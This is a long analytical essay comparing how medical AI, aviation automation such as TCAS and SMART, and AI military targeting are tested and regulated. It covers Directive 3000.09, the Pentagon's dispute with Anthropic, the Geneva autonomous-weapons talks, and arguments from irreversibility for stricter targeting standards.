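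Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART could not have been responsible because it has no connection to the systems controllers use to track aircraft (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). He later blamed a project to replace old copper wiring, which had flooded the network with data (WGAU, *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, 2026). More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and controllers had to guide them to landing with unreliable radar data and radio links.

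SMART's separation from those systems is its main safeguard. If it makes a poor forecast, several people can reject the resulting plan, and if none of them does, controllers can still keep the aircraft apart. These checks justify asking for less evidence than for a flight-control computer, but not withholding that evidence from the people who have to use the tool.

### The machine that pilots must obey

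Airliners already carry a system whose instructions override the controller's, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The United States made it compulsory on larger airliners in the early 1990s, after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. TCAS runs on conventional software, without machine learning.

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, devices that reply automatically with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking. TCAS then estimates the time left before the aircraft are closest:

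time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying head-on at a combined 900 knots are 40 seconds apart at a distance of ten nautical miles. At cruising height, TCAS warns the pilots of traffic at about 48 seconds and gives an instruction, called a resolution advisory, at about 35. (It uses shorter times at lower altitudes, and a minimum distance for aircraft that are converging slowly.)

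TCAS calculates what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, assuming the pilot reacts in about five seconds. It normally chooses the direction that gives more vertical distance at the closest point, but avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude if it can. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough room. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one tells its pilot to climb and the other tells its pilot to descend.

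Its successor, ACAS X, reaches an instruction differently. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, then gave a cost to each bad outcome. A near-collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing an earlier instruction costs something in between. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected cost of every instruction in every situation:

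Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here *s* is the present situation, including both aircraft's vertical speeds and the height between them, *a* is a possible instruction, and C is the immediate cost. The remaining term is the sum, over every situation *s′* that might follow, of its probability times the cost of the best instruction *a′* available there. A computer calculates these costs before the system flies and stores them in a table. Because sensors are imperfect, in flight ACAS X weights the stored costs by how likely each situation is and gives the instruction with the lowest total. In simulations it lowered the risk of collision while giving fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS.

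The table in ACAS X has far too many entries for a person to read through, so the system is harder to follow than its predecessor. But its designers can state what it optimises, and the table does not change between flights.

### The Überlingen collision

For years the rules were unclear about what a pilot should do if TCAS and the controller gave conflicting instructions. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one captain followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of the one from TCAS. About 100 people were injured when he dived to avoid the other aircraft.

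On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two positions while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning equipment and the main telephone lines. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about the TCAS commands. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

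The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, made explicit that a pilot must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse an instruction when one of the pilots doesn't comply.

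TCAS is nominally a decision-support system, since a pilot usually has to move the controls, but the pilot no longer makes the decision except in an emergency. Blanchard and Bruun consider it dangerous for people to passively approve a machine's recommendations in targeting. The rules for collision avoidance come close to requiring pilots to do this, because coordination between two aircraft fails if either crew stops to second-guess the machine.

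### Why people accepted it

TCAS has a very narrow job. It gives only vertical instructions, for less than a minute, and does not plan routes or manage traffic. Close to the ground it gives no instructions, because a descent there could be fatal. This limit mattered in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport and 67 people died. The airliner's crew received a traffic warning, but the aircraft was too low for TCAS to give them instructions.

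The expected behaviour is also unusually easy to specify. Everyone agrees on what a collision is, and the relevant facts are mostly positions and speeds. Engineers could therefore publish the logic in detail and test it in millions of simulated encounters based on radar recordings. With ACAS X, they could also calculate tables of advice for every situation in the model, though the model simplifies real air traffic. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues checked an early version of the tables against a mathematical proof of safe behaviour and found situations in which the advice could lead to a collision under the researchers' assumptions.

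It also matters that nobody involved wants the system to fail. Each aircraft announces its own altitude, and both crews benefit if the other's equipment works. In war, an enemy has good reason to hide or send false signals. Even friendly interference can cause trouble. FedScoop describes how the US Secret Service's counter-drone equipment set off collision alerts at Reagan National. A needless instruction to climb normally just wastes some fuel and frightens people. The same rate of false alarms would be far harder to accept if each alarm led to an attack.

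TCAS shows that a machine should sometimes overrule a person when lives are at stake, but the conditions that made its authority reasonable are mostly missing when a machine identifies human targets. Some defensive weapons come closer to meeting those conditions. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, for example, also has seconds to act and a fairly well-defined object to recognise.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

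Aviation's method depends on judging honestly and accurately how severe a failure would be. On the Boeing 737 MAX that judgement was wrong, and two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, which allowed the design to depend on a single sensor. In choosing that classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. During development, Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful without adequately reconsidering what would happen if it activated by mistake.

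In both accidents a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. The Indonesian captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so he had probably never heard of it. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

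MCAS contained no AI, and any engineer with access to the code could have understood its rules, but that did not protect the passengers. The safeguards failed because Boeing made unrealistic assumptions about what a surprised crew could do, and because the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, did not fully understand how the system had changed. Safeguards could fail in the same way for an AI product if its maker described it as merely advisory and assumed that the user would catch its mistakes.

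Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator for an MCAS failure.

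## What must a military show before it uses AI to choose targets?

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because the law gave them power over aircraft that other people build and fly. No outside regulator has that power over a country's weapons. Armed forces decide for themselves whether a new system is fit for use, and most of their rules cover weapons rather than software that recommends targets.

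### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

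In Britain, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence research centre conduct the reviews. They consider whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

Suppose the weapon is a drone that recognises tanks and attacks them by itself. The reviewers would want to know how often it mistook a tractor for a tank in trials, since a weapon that cannot tell the two apart is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. They might approve it for open desert and forbid its use near farms. But the protocol doesn't specify an error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, so two states could get the same test results for the same drone and reach opposite conclusions.

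Outsiders would probably never learn of the disagreement. The protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority of member states are known to have a standing procedure for conducting them.

### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. People have often misread the policy. A former Pentagon official recalls in War on the Rocks that some campaigners thought the 2012 version let the military stockpile killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited them.

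The directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define the phrase. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the US government told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying it in the new version of the directive. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone that hunts for vehicles. But the directive sets no minimum that an official could cite to reject a weapon for allowing too little human judgement.

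Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to deceive it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt the operator for more input. The technology must also be explainable to the relevant personnel. The FDA has no general explainability requirement for the devices it clears.

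Most new autonomous weapons then need approval from senior officials at two points:

1. **Before formal development**, the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
2. **Before use in the field**, the head of acquisition takes the research chief's place, and the three officials check the test results, the training, the arrangements for monitoring and the final legal review.

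The officials may have to repeat both reviews if engineers substantially change the algorithms or commanders want to use the weapon against a different kind of target. The FDA treats significantly changed devices similarly.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. These include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

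It can be hard to tell whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. A person selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it. If they may, software does much of the selecting, in a weapon that no senior official had to review.

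The directive doesn't set a numerical safety target either. It makes the research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't state them. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some definition like this is unavoidable, because the only way to eliminate the risk is never to fire. Aviation regulators also accept some risk, but they publish the figure, and they aren't the buyers of the aircraft.

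On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published an update, and the 2023 text remained the public standard.

### Software that only recommends

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". If a missile launcher has software that suggests targets to its operator, the testing rules apply to that software as part of the weapon. As the Pentagon currently reads the rules, they don't cover a separate program that recommends targets for many different weapons, such as the Maven Smart System. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a permanent, formally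 funded programme and effectively central to its plan to connect all its forces. Yet officials still apply the directive to drones and munitions but not to the software that directs them.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would close part of the gap, but the definition, read literally, would still leave out a system like Lavender, because an analyst has to accept each name before anyone attacks.

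In 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that addressed such software more directly. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to detect whether civilians were present, unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained personnel oversaw the estimates. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's policy and its associated guidance. It called for a replacement within 90 days and a classified annex, so US forces may have classified rules for targeting software. The Pentagon's 2020 general principles for AI also call for testing within well-defined uses, but they do not include a pass mark.

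### Britain and the European Union

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry, including software that only gives advice, so its scope is wider than the American directive's. Teams have to assess a system's ethical, legal and safety risks, and each major branch of the ministry appoints a senior officer to be responsible for its AI. The ministry supervises itself, as the American military does under its directive. JSP 936 is internal policy, so a civilian injured by a British strike could not sue for a breach of it.

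The British standard for human involvement is also worded loosely. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the wording in JSP 936 ("appropriate human oversight") with NATO's ("appropriate levels of judgment and care") and that of a group of 42 states ("meaningful human control"). Tan considers the last phrase as ambiguous as the American one, though it sounds the most demanding of the three. None of these phrases makes clear whether an officer who approves a target after twenty seconds has met the standard.

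The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells AI for reading medical scans generally has to manage risks, document its data and allow for human oversight, but the Act places none of these duties on a company that sells target-recognition software only to armies. If a police force later adopts the same software, the Act applies to that use.

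EU lawmakers gave two reasons for excluding military AI from the AI Act. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the lawmakers considered international humanitarian law better suited to AI that uses lethal force. The first reason is a real legal limit on the EU's powers. The second is weaker, because humanitarian law governs how people conduct attacks and contains nothing like the Act's detailed requirements for data, documentation and monitoring. The two kinds of law could apply together, as medical negligence law and device regulation do.

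### The three fields compared

The table uses mainly American rules, since they are the most fully documented in all three fields.

| | Medical AI | Aviation | AI targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent regulator** | The FDA | The FAA for aircraft; a separate office within the FAA for its own air traffic control | None outside the military's own government |
| **Numerical safety target** | No general target; some trials set a pass mark in advance | For aircraft systems, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours; none announced for SMART | None published |
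| **Evidence before use** | Usually tests against an older device; clinical evidence for high-risk devices | More evidence for systems whose failure would be more severe | For autonomous weapons, a legal review, realistic tests and usually two senior reviews; for separate support software, no specific public requirement |
| **Public data** | Some, with many gaps | Published standards and accident reports; little on SMART | Almost none |
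| **Duty to report failures** | Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA | Operators must report accidents and serious incidents to outside investigators | Troops report suspected violations of the law of war internally; no duty to report AI errors to an outside safety body |
| **Power to withdraw the system** | The FDA can order a recall | Regulators can ground an aircraft | Commanders and political leaders |

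Enforceable requirements are stricter for medical AI than for AI targeting, even though public argument about targeting includes demands, up to a complete ban, that hardly anyone makes of software that reads medical scans. A company that wants to sell software for spotting eye disease must satisfy an agency that has no stake in the sale. An armed force can start using software that marks people for attack once its own officials approve it, and nobody has to tell the public that the software exists.

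Directive 3000.09 is stricter on paper than much of the FDA's regime, and courts can try a commander for deliberately attacking civilians. But a criminal trial comes after the deaths and is not meant to measure how often a system makes mistakes. The directive's strict provisions are also hard for outsiders to check. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the senior reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

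### Why governments want separate rules

Governments have serious reasons for not copying the civilian system, including the need for secrecy. When a medical company publishes the weaknesses of its software, doctors can work around them, but if an army revealed that its drones fail to recognise tanks under wet branches, the enemy would cover its tanks with them. An enemy might also use a published safety target to work out how close to civilians he had to stand to avoid being attacked.

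Time is a stronger reason. Patients can usually have the existing test while their doctor waits for a new device, but soldiers may have no alternative if the enemy has just made their equipment useless. Remotely piloted drones need a radio link, which electronic jamming can cut. The former official writing in War on the Rocks concludes from Ukraine that this makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. CSIS reports that drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of that war. An army that spent two years certifying each software update would therefore be fighting with obsolete weapons for most of the war. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected "slow-moving bureaucracy" on the same grounds.

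Governments also have a duty to protect their own people. In April 2026 Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E, and according to CSIS the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. An uncrewed aircraft would not have needed a rescue. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities. A government that delayed an effective defence to improve its paperwork would have to answer to the families of those killed. The enemy may not wait. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and writes that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each attack.

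If an epidemic can justify a lower standard of evidence in medicine, an invasion can justify one for AI that chooses targets. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA authorised tests and vaccines for emergency use on less evidence than it normally requires.

These points justify faster decisions and less publicity, but they don't justify going without an independent check. In the pandemic an outside regulator still decided whether the evidence was good enough, and it could revoke an authorisation when better evidence arrived. Inspectors with security clearances could do the same for targeting software without publishing anything. The Pentagon already has an office that evaluates weapons tests independently of the armed services and reports to Congress, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025. Urgency is also a poor argument when planners use a system, such as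 a database of potential targets, over months or years.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, researchers at the AI Now Institute, dispute the idea that lower standards make a country safer. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they point out that defence systems have had to meet strict risk thresholds since the Cold War, when engineers developed some of the first formal risk analyses for nuclear systems. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced these standards with vaguer ideas of safety and used talk of an arms race to justify the change. An army that accepts the weaker thresholds gets systems that are less reliable and easier for an enemy to sabotage. Its rivals may then feel obliged to lower their standards too, which would create the race that was used to justify the change.

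In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could similarly endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

Khlaaf and West's argument is convincing for errors that hurt the army that makes them. A commander has a strong reason to reject a weapon that might fire on his own side or fail in battle. He has less selfish reason to reject one that works well against the enemy but sometimes kills foreign civilians. Patients and airline passengers can sue, complain to their representatives or take their business elsewhere, and regulators exist partly because they did. The people most exposed to AI targeting usually can't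 vote in the country that uses it. An army's self-interest will therefore lead it to do some of the necessary testing, but probably too little of the testing that protects civilians on the other side.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

With few legal limits on military AI, the contract terms of a private company, Anthropic, became one of the most disputed restrictions in the United States. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude AI models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so this would include use in any autonomous weapon that passes the Pentagon's own reviews.

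Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it. These included designating the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier's products from federal contracts.

The government made the designations under two different laws, and the courts have disagreed about them. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The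 Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government reasonably argues that it, rather than a company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a general, but neither can do much about a company's terms of service. A supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would also put soldiers in danger. The June memorandum therefore requires the national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or substantially alter AI they depend on.

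A limit agreed in advance is different from a switch the supplier can use at any time. Medical device companies routinely state what their products are for, and the FDA holds them to those statements. An army that dislikes a supplier's limits can buy from someone else, but the Pentagon went further and tried to penalise its supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic's restrictions were still a poor substitute for law, because they bound only its own customers and it could have changed them whenever it liked. A US Senate panel has since approved its own rules on military AI and autonomous weapons.

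### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee on the question, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a United Nations resolution on these weapons.

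Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a minority can block a majority. The 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

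On 21 November the states agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. They did not decide whether the text would be binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having several features at once, including that nobody can stop them after activation. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a country could support that ban and keep developing most other autonomous weapons.

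The ICRC wants binding rules that cover much more. Besides its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, it would prohibit any whose effects the user cannot adequately predict or explain. It would allow the rest only with limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and their use where civilians are present, and only if a person could intervene. These conditions resemble the restrictions that made TCAS acceptable.

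Even the ICRC's version would exclude much of AI targeting, because the Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons. The new rules would not cover a database that recommends people to an analyst, as long as the analyst had to approve each name. Any member state can still block the text in 2028.

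## Does it matter that a killing cannot be undone?

An army can't reverse a mistaken strike, which makes loose military rules more dangerous. This is perhaps the simplest reason for wanting a stricter standard for AI targeting.

Suppose an intelligence analyst thinks a man is probably a fighter. If the army waits a day, drone footage may show him opening his bakery at dawn, and the army can take him off its list. If it has already killed him, the footage comes too late. An act that nobody can undo carries the risk of being wrong, and it also destroys the chance to use whatever people learn afterwards. Waiting has a value of its own because it preserves that chance.

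### How much waiting is worth

Economists first worked out this value for decisions about the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, explains that Arrow and Fisher imagined a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers.

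Suppose that a government would gain $60 million by logging such a forest. Keeping it would be worth $100 million if it contains a plant that yields a new medicine and $10 million if it doesn't, and the chances are even. On average, keeping the forest is worth $55 million, so logging looks slightly better. But a survey lasting a year would settle whether the plant is there. A government that waited could keep the forest if the survey found the plant and log it otherwise:

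(½ × $100 million) + (½ × $60 million) = $80 million

That is $20 million more than the government would get by logging at once. It should wait as long as the survey and the delay together cost less than $20 million. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a general formula, which for this example comes to:

value of waiting = E[max(L, K)] − max(E[L], E[K])

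Here L is the value of logging, K is the value of keeping the forest, and E means the average over all possibilities. The first term is the average result if the government chooses after learning the facts, and the second is the result if it chooses beforehand. The first is never smaller than the second.

Waiting has no value if the trees would grow back overnight, since the government could log first and change its mind later. It also has no value if the survey can't reveal anything. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that if ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay."

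There is some evidence that armies can gain from waiting and watching. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan took more account of civilians when planning operations, partly by using surveillance to learn what ordinary life in an area looked like. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, judged from the available data that these efforts reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. The forces made several changes at once, so the data don't isolate the effect of waiting and watching.

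### Death is permanent in every field

A death from a missed tumour or a plane crash is as permanent as a death in a drone strike. If permanence alone justified a stricter standard, it would justify one in all three fields.

Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can get the time back. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't justify elaborate precautions. He also describes a second sense, in which a loss is irreversible because the thing lost was unique and no payment can replace it. That is true of every human life, whether the AI that contributed to the death was used to select targets, treat patients or direct aircraft.

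Philosophers have had a similar argument about the death penalty. Its opponents often object that a court can release a wrongly convicted prisoner but can't revive an executed one. *Is the Death Penalty Irrevocable?* (Davis, 1984) replies that nobody can give a prisoner back his lost years either. Davis thought the main difference between execution and imprisonment was how long people have to discover the error and cancel the sentence. On his version of the argument, fallible people should, other things being equal, avoid a penalty that makes correction less likely.

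Yost (2023), in *The Impermissibility of Execution*, objects that a released prisoner at least regains control over his life. The state might pay an executed man's daughter a million dollars, and he might even have thought the bargain worthwhile, but it can't give him back that control. This is a good reason to distinguish execution from prison, but not a death in hospital from a death in an air strike, because neither victim regains control. Davis's version is more useful for comparing uses of AI, since the chance of correcting an error varies between them.

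### From the output to the harm

If software wrongly flags a mammogram, the woman is normally treated only if a radiologist, further imaging and a biopsy all fail to catch the mistake. The biopsy lets a pathologist examine the tissue itself, while the software had only the image. If the tissue is healthy, she has had some anxious weeks and a minor procedure.

If a planning tool such as SMART proposes sending too many flights through the same airspace and traffic managers accept the plan, a controller can still slow or turn some of the aircraft, and their passengers arrive late.

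Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* gives a fictional example of targeting, based on technology that armies already use. Algorithms scan satellite images of a town for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre visited by unmarked trucks that could be carrying weapons or food. An analyst could ask for a closer look, a commander could refuse to authorise a strike, and the crew could call it off if they saw children. The last of the six stages, an assessment after the strike, may prevent the next mistake, but it can't help anyone the strike has killed.

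| | Wrongly flagged scan | Faulty traffic plan | Wrong target nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks before serious harm** | Radiologist, further imaging, biopsy, patient | Traffic managers, controller, conflict alarm, pilots | Analyst, surveillance team, commander, crew |
| **Time available** | Usually weeks | Hours for the plan, minutes or seconds for a conflict | Minutes to weeks |
| **New evidence** | Tissue from the patient | Current positions of the aircraft | Fresh surveillance, if someone orders it |
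| **Correction after people act** | Often possible, by stopping treatment | Usually possible, by changing the route again | Sometimes possible before impact, never after a death |

Counting checks is misleading if one mistake can get past several of them together. Each case has about four checks, so targeting looks no worse than the others by that measure. But suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each of three checks catches 80% of the errors that reach it. Eight errors get through if the checks are independent, but 200 get through if the people doing them all rely on the same file and miss the same errors.

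A biopsy is largely independent of the image that led to it, but the checks in targeting may depend on the same file that identified the target. If a surveillance team finds a man where the file places him, that confirms his location but is no evidence that he is a fighter. The commander may then read the same file with the team's confirmation added. An army can make the checks more independent by looking for evidence from a separate source, but that takes time and people.

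Patients and pilots can also catch the software's mistakes, because they have information the software lacks and a strong reason to speak up if something seems wrong. A man on a target list usually doesn't know he is on it, so he can't point out a mistake.

Correction can also stop an error from repeating. A person controlling a weapon can shut it down if it starts to fail. Gizmodo describes the concern of Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, that an autonomous weapon may do much more damage before anyone can intervene. For example, a weapon that wrongly attacked two vehicles an hour and stayed out of radio contact for three hours would hit six. Someone in contact with the weapon could not undo the first attack but might prevent the other five. Faulty scan-reading software can also repeat an error across thousands of patients, though usually more slowly.

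### Machines that leave little time

*Arguing Machines* (2017), a study of how people can supervise opaque AI, focuses on decisions in which a single error is likely to hurt someone directly. It lists medicine, aviation and autonomous weapons as fields where AI makes life-critical decisions. People accept such machines in medicine and aviation.

An automated insulin pump takes readings from a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose by itself, often while its user is asleep. Many pumps do this with conventional control software rather than machine learning. Nobody approves each adjustment or can remove the insulin afterward, and a large overdose can kill. The main protection is that the pump normally works in small steps. If one dose is a little too high, the next readings should show it, and the pump can reduce or pause delivery and sound an alarm so the user can eat some sugar.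 A faulty sensor could defeat several of these safeguards at once. Still, the pump has a chance to correct a small error before it becomes fatal, and a missile strike offers no comparable chance.

Pilots have well under a minute to respond to a collision-avoidance order, and they must normally obey it. Sunstein notes that flexibility is sometimes undesirable and that people may choose to give it up, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. After the Überlingen collision, the aviation authorities similarly removed most of the pilot's freedom to reconsider at the last moment.

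The time available to catch a mistake doesn't seem to be all that determines how much scrutiny a system needs. Planners may add a bridge or an officer's name to a target list weeks before an attack, which can leave far more time than either machine does. By that measure alone, the software that proposed the name would need less scrutiny than an insulin pump, which is hard to believe, especially for a system like Lavender that can flag people in large numbers.

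Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look again. If ten analysts each work 40 hours a week for four weeks to check 12,000 names, they can spend eight minutes on each name. The length of the review period alone would not show how little time that is. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

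Delay can also introduce errors, because a military target may have become a civilian one by the day of the attack. A long delay is therefore a safeguard only if someone checks the target again shortly before the strike.

### When holding fire is irreversible

Holding fire can also lead to irreversible deaths, as when a ship's crew waits for more information about an incoming missile and the missile hits. Sunstein makes the same point about environmental policy, where there may be irreversible losses on both sides and people then have to compare how likely and how large they are. In the forest example, little was lost by waiting a year. The crew may lose their ship by waiting a few seconds, and they are unlikely to learn enough in that time to justify the risk.

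Even people who want to slow weapons down accept that some defensive systems must act without delay. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026), from an American advocacy group, exempts such systems from its proposal that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon may use lethal force. The figure is based partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars can understand a situation. People grasp very little in under three seconds, and extra time brings little improvement after about seven. But the paper also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a weapon's recommendation. If so, a five-second minimum would seldom help.

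Air defence can also kill the wrong people, and those deaths cannot be undone. When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. The US Army then ordered launchers onto standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire, giving them a chance to correct a mistake. According to ARI, an officer who intended only to prepare later ordered launchers back to ready status, without realising that this removed the safeguard, and the system automatically engaged another friendly aircraft.

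Where seconds matter, most of the correction has to happen earlier, when commanders decide where, when and against what the weapon may fire.

Holding fire often does less harm when the target poses no immediate threat. An army that lets a suspected fighter go tonight may be able to find him again next week. It may also lose him, and he may kill someone in the meantime. A commander can reasonably cite those risks as a reason to strike now, but he should have some evidence that they are likely. Otherwise, he could justify any attack by treating the target as a threat as urgent as an incoming missile.

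### Which decisions call for more caution

The argument from irreversibility is strongest when few independent checks remain, more evidence would probably arrive, and waiting would do little harm. These conditions hold for a strike on a man asleep at home who was selected mainly from his phone records. They also hold for an attack by an autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its operators while searching for parked trucks, because the operators can no longer act on anything they learn.

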